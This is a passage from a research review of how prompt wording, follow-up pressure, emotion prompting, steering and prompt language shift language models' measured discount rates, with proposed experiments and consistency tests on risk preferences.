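| Strain scenario in a fresh conversation, against plain questions | 1.4-fold | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| The same, without questionnaires that gave one letter throughout | 1.1-fold | 0.9 to 1.3 |
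| Pressure sentence as a follow-up, against the first answers | 12.6-fold | 9.7 to 16.6 |

The Kirby scale has three questions at each of nine levels of k, and the levels are about 2.5 times apart. If a model's answers are consistent, the 12.6-fold rise in k means that it switched to the sooner option on about eight of the 27 questions. The 2.8-fold rise means a switch on three or four questions, and the 1.4-fold rise means a switch on one.

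If k rises from 0.001 to 0.0126, the present value of $100 due in 30 days falls from about $97 (100/1.03) to about $73 (100/1.378). Even after this large drop, the model is only about as impatient as Kirby's human controls, who had a k of 0.013.

The strain effect disappeared when Ozer and Nti excluded questionnaires answered with the same letter throughout (44 of the 630 from fresh conversations), though this filter can also remove real answers. They don't report a filtered figure for the pressure sentence, so repeated letters may also explain part of the 2.8-fold rise.

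GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not respond to the pressure sentence in a fresh conversation. The rise came from Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Opus. If the first three did not change at all, the other four must have risen about sixfold on average to produce the overall 2.8-fold rise.

The same sentence had a much wider effect when it was sent as a follow-up. Answers became less patient in 87% of the 209 two-turn conversations and more patient in 1.4%. In about 27 conversations, then, they did not become less patient. Even if all 27 came from the three models that had ignored the sentence in fresh conversations, those models would still have become less patient in more than two thirds of their two-turn conversations. The first-turn answers were no different from the plain answers in fresh conversations, so the change came with the follow-up.

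### Why the second set of answers changed

Ozer and Nti conclude that models treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer. They connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to give the answer the user seems to want.

Children also change their answers when someone asks again. In *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006), 136 children aged five, seven and nine answered 20 questions, each asked three times, about a presentation they had watched a week earlier. They kept the same answer for only three quarters of the questions, and those who changed usually did so at the second asking. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) found that four- and five-year-olds changed more often when the person asking knew the answer.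 That is sensible, since someone who knows the answer has less reason to ask again after hearing the correct one. But nobody can know the correct answer to a choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days, so asking a model again can only hint at what the user wants.

A real effect of pressure should have appeared just as strongly in a fresh conversation. Measured on the logarithm of k, the fresh-conversation effect is only about 40% of the follow-up effect. Even that part may have little to do with strain, because the scenario about failure and frustration did almost nothing. (The comparison isn't perfect, since "pressure" suggests urgency, while criticism of past failures is no reason to need money today.)

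Anchoring on the first answer would normally have worked against the change. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options, then let it change its answer. When the model could see its first answer and received no new information, it never switched. However, it gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer compared with advice that supported it. If the models on the Kirby questionnaire also tended to stick to visible answers, the follow-up must have been strong enough to overcome that tendency.

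An earlier answer doesn't always make later answers more like it, though. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted either "Yes" or "No" as a model's own earlier answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport. Across 22 open-weight models, the inserted answer changed the odds of a "Yes" to a different question on the same subject, raising them for some pairs of questions and lowering them for others. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose choices followed option order in the deadline test, changing only the system prompt reversed the effect of the earlier answer. Some of the shift on the Kirby questionnaire could therefore come from the earlier answers themselves, rather than from the model guessing what the user wants. But Armstrong tested pairs of different questions, and the effect may differ when the same question is repeated.

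Compliance with the wording explains more of the result. The word "honest" implies that the first answers were not honest, and the instruction to imagine pressure suggests which way to change them. A model can show the effect of pressure by departing from its plain answers only if they are already in the conversation. In a fresh conversation, "the same questions" doesn't refer to anything, so the same sentence had a different meaning there.

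Ozer and Nti's pilot study included a cruder version of this. All 13 models preferred three pieces of candy in two days to one piece now, but they all switched when they were told that they were under pressure and did not want to wait. Ozer and Nti don't count this as a finding, because the prompt stated the preference. The prompt in the follow-up on the Kirby questionnaire only hints at that preference.

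More careless answering could also have raised k, because most of the models started near the patient end of the scale. Answering all 27 questions at random would give an average k of about 0.006, 20 times the lowest baseline. But carelessness can't explain every case. In the pilot, Qwen went from waiting on every question to taking today's money on 21 of the 27, more than the 13 or 14 expected from random answers.

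### The missing control

The experiment has no condition in which the model answers the plain questions and then receives a neutral request to answer them again, so we can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the pressure sentence. The table gives k relative to plain questions in a fresh conversation.

| | No pressure sentence | Pressure sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 1 | 2.8 |
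| After a first set of answers | Not tested | 12.6 |

If repetition and pressure each multiplied k independently, repeating the question neutrally would raise k by a factor of 12.6/2.8, or 4.5. If neutral repetition did not change k, the empty cell would be 1, and the large effect would require both the earlier answers and the wording of the follow-up. In that case, Ozer and Nti would be right that the conversation matters but wrong about the effect of repeating the question.

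*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) did include this control for factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and then received one of several follow-ups. After "Again, briefly", 16 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. After a message that called the answer wrong without suggesting another, 83 did. These counts exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. A request for "honest responses" falls between the two messages, since it casts doubt on the first answer without calling it wrong.

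This makes it less likely that repetition alone caused the 12.6-fold rise, but trivia questions aren't very similar to choices about money. A model may keep giving the same answer about who wrote a novel because it learned that fact in training, but no such fact settles a choice between two hypothetical payments. Qwen2.5-7B is also much smaller and older than the models that Ozer and Nti used.

Running the neutral repetition on a model that starts near the middle of the Kirby scale, perhaps because of a persona, would help because its answers could move in either direction. If repetition only makes the model change its answer, the model should become more patient about as often as less patient, whereas if repetition hints at pressure, it should choose today's money more often. Until someone runs such a test, the safest way to compare conditions is to use a fresh conversation for each. Ozer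 and Nti warn that other multi-turn studies may have measured a reaction to the conversation instead of the intended manipulation.

### Sadness set by a prompt and by steering

A prompt that tells a model it is under pressure or sad also gives it a premise to reason from. Tak and colleagues compared such prompts with a method that changes the model's internal state and leaves the prompt alone. Their human benchmark is "myopic misery", the finding by Lerner, Li and Weber (2013) that sad people are less willing to wait for a larger sum.

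In the first method, the prompt asks the model to pretend to feel an emotion at a stated strength, usually with examples of emotional text. The second method, activation steering, adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Tak and colleagues derived the vector from texts labelled as emotional or neutral. With h for the activations at one layer and v for the emotion's direction, the steered activations are

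h + β × v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, so β sets the strength. In Qwen3-4B, the method worked best at layers 25 and 26, with β between 20 and 40.

Prompting a model to act afraid and steering it towards fear can affect its reasoning very differently. Without any emotion, Qwen3-8B answered "Indifferent" when choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. When the prompt asked it to pretend to be afraid, it considered what a frightened person would do and took the $100. When it was steered towards fear, it wrote that it was shaking. It then lost track of the question and kept asking which option was worse, but also ended with the $100. If the $100 was its answer to which option was worse, it preferred to wait, so the same answer could reflect opposite preferences.

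The methods also differed in strength when the model chose between a gamble and a sure sum. Even a prompt for mild fear made Qwen3-4B refuse nearly every gamble, whatever the odds. Steering shifted its choices gradually as β increased, though at high values of β its choices depended less on the expected gain.

Tak and colleagues report that neither method of making models sad shifted choices towards the sooner payment consistently across models. Several of the sad models did not wait more often as the premium per day of delay increased. This tendency to wait more for a higher premium was weaker in Qwen3-4B and the thinking version of Olmo 3 than in the Llama models, and sometimes it was not steady. The results are hard to compare with human impatience because most of the models' choice surfaces lacked the expected shape even before the researchers changed the models' mood.

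*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) similarly found that emotional context introduced before the Iowa Gambling Task did not significantly change models' long-run choices on average, although it does change people's. In this card game, the decks with the biggest immediate wins lose money over time. Anger did make the models less sensitive to penalties, and in some settings it made them explore less and settle on a strategy sooner.

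The results may be mixed because a model given a mood in the prompt acts on common beliefs about that mood, which is roughly how Tak and colleagues suggest prompting works. Most people would guess that fear makes someone avoid a gamble, but fewer would guess that sadness makes someone take $20 today over $25 in two weeks. The link between pressure and wanting money now is much more obvious, which may be why one sentence about pressure shifted four models' choices even in a fresh conversation.

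## Prompt language and future-tense grammar

GPT-3.5 chose the later option more than five times as often in Malay as in Russian, even though translation shouldn't change the question. Goli and Singh, who found this, link some of the variation between languages to grammar, because both models they tested were slightly more patient in languages that don't require a future tense. The idea comes from a well-known but disputed hypothesis that people who speak such languages are more patient.

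### The future-tense hypothesis

Languages differ in their future-time reference (FTR), the way they mark that an event is in the future. A German speaker can say "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino", literally "I go tomorrow to the cinema", where only "morgen" shows the time. German also has a future form with the verb "werden", but speakers can leave it out. An English speaker usually says "I will go" or "I'm going to go". Economists who study FTR therefore call German a weak-FTR language and English a strong-FTR one.

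Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Language and economic behaviour*, point out that English allows the present tense for future schedules ("The Bears play at 7pm") and some plans. Languages are classified by how they express predictions. English requires "It will rain tomorrow", while Dutch allows "Morgen regent het" ("Tomorrow it rains").

Chen (2011), in *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, proposed that people see the future as more distant if their language requires them to mark it grammatically whenever they mention it. They would then discount later rewards more steeply and save less.

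Chen also suggested a second mechanism, in which a separate future tense gives speakers a more precise idea of when something will happen. Precision can lower the value of a later reward because discount curves flatten as the delay grows. For someone with k = 0.01, $100 due in exactly 30 days has a present value of $76.92. If the same person thinks the money is equally likely to come in 10 days or in 50, its value averages (90.91 + 66.67)/2 = $78.79. The reward is worth more with the vaguer date because coming 20 days early adds more value than coming 20 days late takes away.

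### Evidence from people

Chen (2013) found that speakers of weak-FTR languages save more, retire with more wealth, smoke less and are less often obese. The pattern appears across countries and among demographically similar people within the same country.

Switzerland allows a closer comparison, because its language border separates people who live under the same national government. Robertson and colleagues cite a study in which German-speaking Swiss households saved more and borrowed less than French-speaking ones. Goli and Singh cite a 2021 study by Herz and colleagues, which examined intertemporal choices on both sides of the border, as consistent with the hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues found that German-speaking schoolchildren were more willing to wait than Italian-speaking ones in a city where about half the residents speak each language. But neighbours who speak different languages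 may also differ in upbringing, media and religion, so none of these comparisons isolates grammar.

Related languages cause another problem. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish inherited much of their grammar from a common ancestor, and their speakers share a lot of history. Three Scandinavian countries with weak-FTR languages and high savings may therefore amount to little more than one observation. In *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, Roberts, Winters and Chen (2015) corrected for the historical and geographic relations between languages, and the correlation between future-tense grammar and saving generally became weaker.

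Randomly assigning the language of a question can separate its effect from that of the respondent's background. Ayres, Kricheli Katz and Regev (2023), in *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior*, asked bilingual people to choose between $3 today and amounts from $3.05 to $7 in a week. Participants spoke one language with weak future-time reference (FTR) (German, Dutch or Mandarin) and one with strong FTR (English, French, Spanish or Hindi), and were randomly assigned to receive the questions in one of the two. Those who received them in the strong-FTR language wanted about 50 cents more to wait. The result held when the researchers excluded any one language or language pair.

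Correcting for fluency makes the estimated effect larger, because participants knew the weak-FTR languages less well and less fluent people were less patient. Participants averaged 7.5 out of 9 on the language test when the questions came in the weak-FTR language, against 8.2 when they came in the strong-FTR language. Without the correction, the share of people who held out for each amount implies an effect of roughly 20 cents. Of the 6,189 people who said they were fluent in both languages, 717 completed the study and passed both language tests, and 565 remained after further exclusions.

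In another experiment, Ayres and colleagues had 570 bilinguals mark on a slider how far away "tomorrow" or "later" felt. Participants put the future slightly farther away in the weak-FTR language (0.59 of the slider's length, against 0.55), the opposite of what Chen's distance mechanism predicts. Their marks were also slightly more scattered in the weak-FTR language, with a standard deviation of 0.34 against 0.33, which Ayres and colleagues take as support for the precision mechanism. This difference seems too small to affect choices much. If the 20-day uncertainty in the example above grew in the same proportion, the $100 would gain about 12 cents in value, while the bilinguals wanted 50 cents more on $3.

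If the future tense itself makes people impatient, adding it to a question should change their answers even within one language. Mandarin speakers can include or omit the word "jiāng" ("will"), and both versions sound natural. Chen, He and Riyanto tested the idea with 314 students in Singapore and Taiwan in *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (a different paper with the same main title). One group saw the word 72 times in the descriptions of the later rewards, and the other group never saw it. The two groups were equally patient, within the margin of error. Robertson and colleagues count at least eight experiments that compared present and future wording and found no significant difference.

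As Chen, He and Riyanto acknowledge, repeating one word a few dozen times cannot replicate a lifetime of speaking a language. Keller, Kiss and Szakál (2024), in *Endogenous language use and patience*, instead studied which tense people choose themselves. They tested Hungarian speakers, who can use either the present or the future tense for future events. Nearly 3,500 students chose between 10,000 forints now and a larger sum in two weeks. They then completed sentences beginning "At the weekend", "In summer" and "In ten years" from a set of words that included verbs in both tenses. Those who used the present tense were not consistently more patient.

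Robertson and colleagues found the opposite relationship. In two samples, English speakers who used the future tense more often had a lower k, although the correlations with log k were weak (−0.20 and −0.15). Dutch speakers showed no clear relationship. The proposed explanation is that "will" expresses certainty, and a more certain reward is worth more. People rated sentences in the future tense as 70–80% certain and sentences with verbs like "may" as 30–40% certain. *Not When But Whether*, which also compares English and Dutch, concludes that obligatory future marking should therefore make people more patient.

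Even so, English speakers as a group had a k about twice that of Dutch speakers in the second of Robertson and colleagues' samples, though the groups hardly differed in the first. Speakers of different languages may well differ in patience, and the language of the question may affect bilinguals' answers, but the future tense seems an unlikely cause of either. A model trained on text from all these speakers could reproduce such differences whatever their cause.

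### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages

Goli and Singh used Chen's classification. Their ten weak-FTR languages are Danish, Estonian, Finnish, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Mandarin, Norwegian and Swedish. The twelve strong-FTR languages are Arabic, Bengali, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. They pooled the answers within each group and, for GPT-4, fitted one δ per group.

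| Measure | Weak-FTR languages | Strong-FTR languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answers: 95% interval for δ | 1.715–1.948 | 1.948–2.210 |
| GPT-4, reasoned answers: 95% interval for δ | 1.206–1.367 | 1.301–1.470 |
| GPT-3.5: share of later choices | 23.2% | 20.4% |

All three rows differ in the direction that Chen's hypothesis predicts, but the differences are modest. At the midpoints of the intervals for direct answers, 1,000 tokens due in a year are worth 353 tokens now in the weak-FTR languages and 325 in the strong-FTR ones. With reasoning, the values are 437 and 419. The intervals for reasoned answers overlap, and the gap between their midpoints is only about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. GPT-3.5's gap of 2.8 percentage points can't reflect a difference in discounting, since this model's choices didn't vary with the size of the later sum.

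Individual languages differ far more than the two groups do. GPT-3.5 chose the later option 37.2% of the time in Malay and 6.6% in Russian, a range eleven times the gap between the groups. When GPT-4 answered directly, its share of later choices ranged from 29% in Malay to 4.9% in Russian.

Malay is a weak-FTR language and Russian a strong-FTR one, so these two account for much of the gap. GPT-3.5 gave the same number of answers in each language, so the averages can be recalculated without them. The weak-FTR average falls from 23.2% to (10 × 23.2 − 37.2)/9 = 21.6%, and the strong-FTR average rises from 20.4% to (12 × 20.4 − 6.6)/11 = 21.7%, which leaves no gap. Dropping the two most favourable cases is not a fair test of a hypothesis, because it would shrink almost any difference, but an effect of grammar should show up in the other 20 languages too.

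The order of the languages also changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and again when GPT-4 reasoned before answering. Goli and Singh call the disagreement between the two models' direct answers concerning for anyone who wants to measure preferences this way. The languages' grammar stayed the same, so something else must determine most of the differences, and its effect depends on the model and the answer format.

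GPT-4's explanations also add little support to the case for grammar. In the topic analysis, the share of text about risk was about 21% lower in strong-FTR languages, relative to the topic's average. The share about urgent needs was 8% lower, and the share about opportunity cost was 14% higher. Goli and Singh suggest that attitudes to risk may be the main reason for the difference in patience. But risk is a reason to take the tokens early, so less talk of it should go with more patience, and GPT-4 was less patient in strong-FTR languages. The higher share for opportunity cost fits better. The risk topic also includes the word "chip", a sign that the topic shares may depend on translation.

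### Why 1,386 cells overstate the certainty

Goli and Singh report a standard error of 0.7 for GPT-3.5's gap of 2.8 points, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. They calculated the standard error by treating the 1,386 combinations of language, delay and interest rate (22 × 9 × 7) as independent clusters, which allows for the similarity of repeated answers to the same question. But grammar varies only between languages, and the 63 combinations in Malay, for example, all share whatever is peculiar to Malay, so they are not independent.

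Suppose a model chooses the later option 30% and 20% of the time in two weak future-time-reference (FTR) languages, and 24% and 14% of the time in two strong-FTR languages. The averages are 25% and 19%, a gap of 6 points. With thousands of answers per language, each share is accurate to within about a point, so the gap is real for these four languages, but it doesn't show that grammar is the cause. Two of the four languages can be labeled "weak-FTR" in six ways, and two of those six produce a gap of at least 6 points in the predicted direction. Labels assigned at random would therefore produce a gap this large a third of the time, and asking more questions in the same four languages would not change that.

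The standard error of the gap between groups of 10 and 12 languages is roughly

√[(τ² + s²) × (1/10 + 1/12)]

where τ is the standard deviation between languages in the same group and s is the sampling error of a single language's share. GPT-3.5 gave 6,300 answers in each language, so s is only about half a point. More answers would reduce s further, but τ would stay the same, and only more languages would reduce its contribution.

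The shares for Malay and Russian set a lower limit on τ. Even if shares were identical among the nine other weak-FTR languages and among the eleven other strong-FTR languages, τ would be about 4.6 points and the standard error about 2, giving a 95% interval for the gap of about −1 to 7 points. The other languages also vary, and a range of 30.6 points across 22 languages would normally correspond to a τ of about 8. The standard error would then be 3.4 points, which is larger than the gap.

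GPT-4's intervals have a similar weakness, because fitting one δ to each pool ignores differences between the languages in it. Some of the languages are also related. Besides the three Scandinavian languages, the weak-FTR group contains two close relatives, Finnish and Estonian, and two varieties of one language, Malay and Indonesian. Its ten members come from five language families, so the number of independent observations is probably well below 22.

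### Translation and the missing future tense

The first option in the English prompt was "Receiving 1000 tokens in a month from now", and the second had the same form. Neither contains a future-tense verb, so the model had no future marking to respond to, even though English is the standard example of a strong-FTR language. The translations may have added a verb in some languages, but the design did not ensure that strong-FTR prompts used the future tense or that weak-FTR prompts left it out.

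Both payments were also at least a month away, which makes the prediction unclear. Suppose k is 0.01 and the choice is between 1,000 tokens in 30 days and a larger sum in 60. The larger sum must be at least 1,000 × 1.6/1.3 = 1,231 tokens to be chosen. If future marking makes both dates feel 30 days more distant, this minimum falls to 1,000 × 1.9/1.6 = 1,188, and speakers of strong-FTR languages would look more patient. If it instead makes every delay feel 50% longer, the minimum rises to 1,000 × 1.9/1.45 = 1,310, and they would look less patient. Ayres and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by offering one payment today.

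Goli and Singh used a separate instance of GPT to translate the prompts from English. Any oddity in a translation affects all 63 questions in that language, so it looks the same in the results as an effect of the language itself. French, for example, uses "dans un mois" for something that happens a month from now and "en un mois" for something that takes a month. A translation that confused the two would make the timing unclear in every French question. Fluent readers would need to check the translations for such mistakes, because collecting more answers wouldn't reveal them.

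Prompts from human-made templates can also differ in meaning between languages. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Han and colleagues, the Arabic and Chinese versions described the outcomes as penalties but told the model to maximise its reward, while the English version told it to minimise its penalty. Han and colleagues therefore treat their five languages as five different prompts, and don't attribute differences in the results to language or culture. These differences were large, and the language in which a model cooperated most varied from model to model.

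### Culture, country and training text

Even with perfect translations, the language groups would differ in more than grammar. The weak-FTR languages in the sample come from northern Europe and from East and Southeast Asia. The strong-FTR group includes the Romance languages, Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. The people who wrote the training text have lived with different incomes, banks and rates of inflation, and may have written about saving in different ways. A model could learn to be more patient in Swedish than in Arabic from what the texts say, even if verb forms had no effect.

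The amount of training text in a language also matters. A model that has seen less of a language may misunderstand the question more often and answer more randomly. Since GPT-3.5 chose the later option only about a fifth of the time overall, random answers would push that share towards 50% and make the model appear more patient. This might explain part of the high share for Malay, although more than half of the Malay answers would have to be random to raise it from 20% to 37%.

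A prompt's language may also suggest where the user lives. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) varied the user's country and asked five recent models how much money would make up for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. All five gave European users the highest compensation on average. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's mean income accounted for more than 80% of the variation in compensation. National patience scores accounted for less than 30% in every model. The price of an hour is not a discount rate, and the models in the price-list study had ignored location. Still, if a Danish prompt makes a model assume a Danish user, Danish wages could affect its answer.

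It's far from certain that a model imitates the speakers of the language it is using. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini predict how survey respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing had chosen between gambles. The predictions were further from the real choices with Chinese prompts than with English ones, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language.

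*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) contains the most closely related comparison between languages. The researchers asked six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or decline a refund in return for an hour's wait before an appointment. The table gives the refund, in euros, at which each model accepted half the time.

| Model | English (strong) | French (strong) | Dutch (weak) | Chinese (weak) |
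|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

The prices don't fit the hypothesis that weak-FTR grammar makes models more willing to wait, which predicts lower prices in the two right-hand columns, Dutch and Chinese. All six models had higher prices in Dutch than in English, and only GPT-4o and Claude had a lower price in Chinese than in both English and French. For four of the six, the price was lowest in English. Cedro and colleagues also changed the type of appointment, the user's gender and the narrative voice, but each of these changes affected the prices less than language did. Llama's price was nearly the same under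 every English wording, but it rejected even €1,000 in Chinese.

This task measures the price of an inconvenience that lasts an hour, so it can't directly confirm or refute a claim about discounting over months. But it shows that changing the language can have a very large effect that doesn't correspond to differences in future-tense grammar. With only four languages, several other ways of grouping them could also produce a pattern in some of the models.

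No one appears to have repeated Goli and Singh's comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Studies of newer models have examined related questions. For example, *EconEvals* (2025) measured patience in models up to Claude 4.5 Sonnet with choices between $100 now and a larger sum later. Its English question uses "receiving" for both options, so it contains no future tense either. The claim that language models are more patient in weak-FTR languages is therefore based on two models from 2023, one of which ignored the amounts.

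### An experiment on grammar alone

A test of the hypothesis has to change the future marking and nothing else. This is possible in German, where "In einem Monat bekommst du 1000 Euro" and "In einem Monat wirst du 1000 Euro bekommen" both mean that you will receive 1,000 euros in a month, but only the second uses the future tense. Mandarin sentences with and without "jiāng" differ in the same way, and Dutch and Hungarian have similar pairs. The other option should be a payment today, so that the marker applies to only one side of the choice.

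Fluent speakers should write the prompts, in several wordings, and other speakers should check that both versions sound natural and mean the same. A third version with a verb like "may" would also be useful. If the model chooses the later payment less often when it "may" arrive, the verb does affect its choices, and a null result for "will" becomes more informative. If the model chooses the later payment more often with "will" than with the present tense, that would support the certainty explanation of Robertson and colleagues.

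The analysis should use one number per language, the difference in the share of later choices between the two versions. The peculiarities of each language then cancel out, because both versions share them. This design also needs much less data. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.8 points within one language requires about 3,400 independent answers per version, roughly half the number GPT-3.5 gave in each language. Detecting the same gap by comparing languages, with a τ of 8 points, would require about 130 languages in each group, but Chen classified only 129 in total, according to Robertson and colleagues.

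The experiment should cover several languages, preferably from different families, because an effect found in one language would apply only to that language. It should also include more than one model, because the order of the languages changed so much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

If the marker made no difference, this would rule out an immediate effect of the tense in the prompt, but not a gradual effect of the grammar in the training text. Chen, He and Riyanto describe the ideal human experiment for the gradual effect, in which two random groups learn the same language from birth, except that future marking is compulsory in one group and optional in the other. No one can do this with children, but a researcher could train two small language models on the same text, with the verbs edited in one copy, and then give both models the same choices. The main obstacle is that small models may not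 trade off amounts and delays well enough for anyone to estimate a discount rate.

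## Tests for a stable preference behind the answers

Almost every prompt feature examined so far shifts the measured discount rate of at least some models. A stable time preference could still lie behind the answers, since people's answers also shift with the method of measurement. To find out, researchers need to decide what would count as a stable preference before they try to measure one.

### What a stable preference requires

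At a minimum, a model should be more likely to wait when the later sum is larger and less likely to wait when the delay is longer. GPT-3.5 failed this test, as did most of the models whose choice surfaces had the wrong shape. A model that passes should also have about the same k when the wording changes but the offer doesn't, and when a price list replaces the Kirby questionnaire. It should give similar answers when a researcher repeats the same prompt, although this is a weak requirement, because a model that always answers "A" meets it. Last, the estimated k should predict choices outside the data used to estimate it. Qwen3-4B did badly on this test, since the median k of its flip points was seven times the k from its questionnaire.

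Asking a model about its preferences in general terms can't replace these tests. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them concrete scenarios where the same principle applied. The probability of siding with the principle differed between the two formats by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. Part of the gap isn't inconsistency, because some of the general questions were about what people usually do, while the scenarios were about the model's own choice.

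It is easier for a model to have a stable ranking of two payments than a stable strength of preference, meaning the odds that it chooses the payment it prefers. In principle, the discount rate k depends only on the ranking, because it is calculated from the amounts at which the model values two payments equally. But near those amounts, a small change in strength is enough to reverse the ranking.

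A model with k = 0.006 and noise of μ = 0.1, choosing between $40 today and a larger sum in 62 days, is indifferent when the larger sum is about $55. If an irrelevant change to the prompt moves its log-odds by 1 towards the $40, the indifference point rises to about $61 and the estimated k to 0.0083. A shift of 1 the other way lowers them to about $50 and 0.0039. If the later sum were $100, the model would almost always wait in all three cases. A test with only easy choices like this one would therefore find a stable preference, even though the estimated k is more than twice as high after the first shift as after the second.

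### Six consistency tests on financial risk

For a model with open weights, a researcher can read the strength of preference directly, because at a temperature of 1 the log-odds of answering "A" instead of "B" equal the difference between the two logits. This makes the random-utility proof by Buchanan and Foster useful in practice, since in studies of people, researchers have to infer utilities from choices.

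Buchanan and Foster tested whether the utilities from different prompts are consistent with each other. They gave 12 models menus of investments. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), such as a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation, or 12% with 20%. The table shows the six tests and the range of average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | What the model has to do | Scores |
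|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the labels on the menu | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical investments equal odds | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a higher return with less risk | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.86–1.00 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as an investment gradually improves | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between A and B when a clearly worse option C joins the menu | 0.12–0.92 |

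The models mostly ranked the investments the same way, but the strength of their preferences shifted with features that should not matter. Failing the reflexivity test costs no money because both options are the same investment, though failing the last test can when A and B are close.

The score for that test is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds between A and B after C appears. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, 0.12, equivalent to a 15-fold change in the odds. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.92, equivalent to a change of less than 20%. But Llama's score is high partly because its choices hardly respond to anything. An extra percentage point of return raises the log-odds by roughly 1.5 in Gemma and 0.04 in Llama. Adding option C therefore had the same effect as changing the return by about 1.8 percentage points in Gemma and about 4.2 in Llama. By this measure, a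 rough conversion from average scores, Llama was affected more than Gemma.

Buchanan and Foster found the stable rankings after averaging the log-odds from both orders of the options, which they did for every test that depends on a ranking. A user sees the options in only one order. In the seven open-weight models, the order determined 14% of the choices in which a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of those in which the two investments had equal estimated value.

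The tests also leave open whether the preference is the same under another wording. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk with a number β, in the formula

value = r − β(r² + s²)

where r is the expected return and s the standard deviation, both in percent. A higher β means more aversion to risk. Under the original wording, Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091. It would need about 3.1 extra percentage points of return to move from an investment with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10% to one with a standard deviation of 20%. When the prompt listed the same figures in a compact format, β fell to 0.00015, and the extra return to a twentieth of a point. Llama passed the monotonicity test perfectly under both wordings. Gemma 4's β, by contrast, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings.

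β also changed when the models reasoned before answering. It fell by more than 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B.

### From risk to time

The random-utility proof covers any one-token choice, so it applies to delayed payments. The tests are also easy to adapt. For the monotonicity test, a model should prefer $50 today to $40 tomorrow. If the menu contains $40 today and $50 in 30 days, adding $35 in 60 days should not change the odds between the first two, because the new option is smaller and later than both.

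Nobody appears to have run the full set of tests on delayed payments. Perfect monotonicity scores for risk don't guarantee good results for time, because many models responded wrongly to longer delays or larger premiums. The two findings are compatible, since one investment in the monotonicity test is better in every respect, whereas the failures over time occurred when a model had to trade money against delay.

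Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B on choices generated with a known β of 0.0045, then estimated β from menus outside the training set and got 0.00456. The trained model treated identical investments almost equally, with a reflexivity score of 0.99, so language models do not inherently treat identical options unequally. Researchers could usefully copy this design by training a model to a k of 0.01 and checking whether the Kirby questionnaire, a price list and a grid of choices all recover that value. If the results disagreed, either the instruments would be at fault or the training would have failed to carry over from one format to another.

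### Comparing instruments on one scale

Converting k and δ into discount factors for the same delay makes the estimates easier to compare. The table gives these factors for 186 days, the longest delay on the Kirby questionnaire, and for three years. For Kirby's controls, the 186-day factor is 1/(1 + 0.013 × 186), or 29%. For GPT-4's direct answers, I used δ = 2, which is close to the middle of the estimated range, so the factor is 3^(−186/365), or 57%.

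| Respondent | Estimate | Value kept after 186 days | Value kept after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the studies that Goli and Singh cite (high end) | δ = 0.3 | 87% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B with a stable job | k = 0.0016 | 77% | 36% |
| GPT-4, direct answers | δ = 2 | 57% | 4% |
| Kirby's controls | k = 0.013 | 29% | 7% |

Both models fall between the two groups of people. Goli and Singh compared GPT-4 with the group in the top row, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared newer models with the group in the bottom row, so they reached opposite conclusions. At 186 days the two models are 20 percentage points apart, while the two human benchmarks are 58 points apart. Much of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from their choice of human benchmark.

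The magnitude effect may explain some of the human gap, because the sums on the Kirby questionnaire are much smaller than, for example, the $500 that Coller and Williams used.

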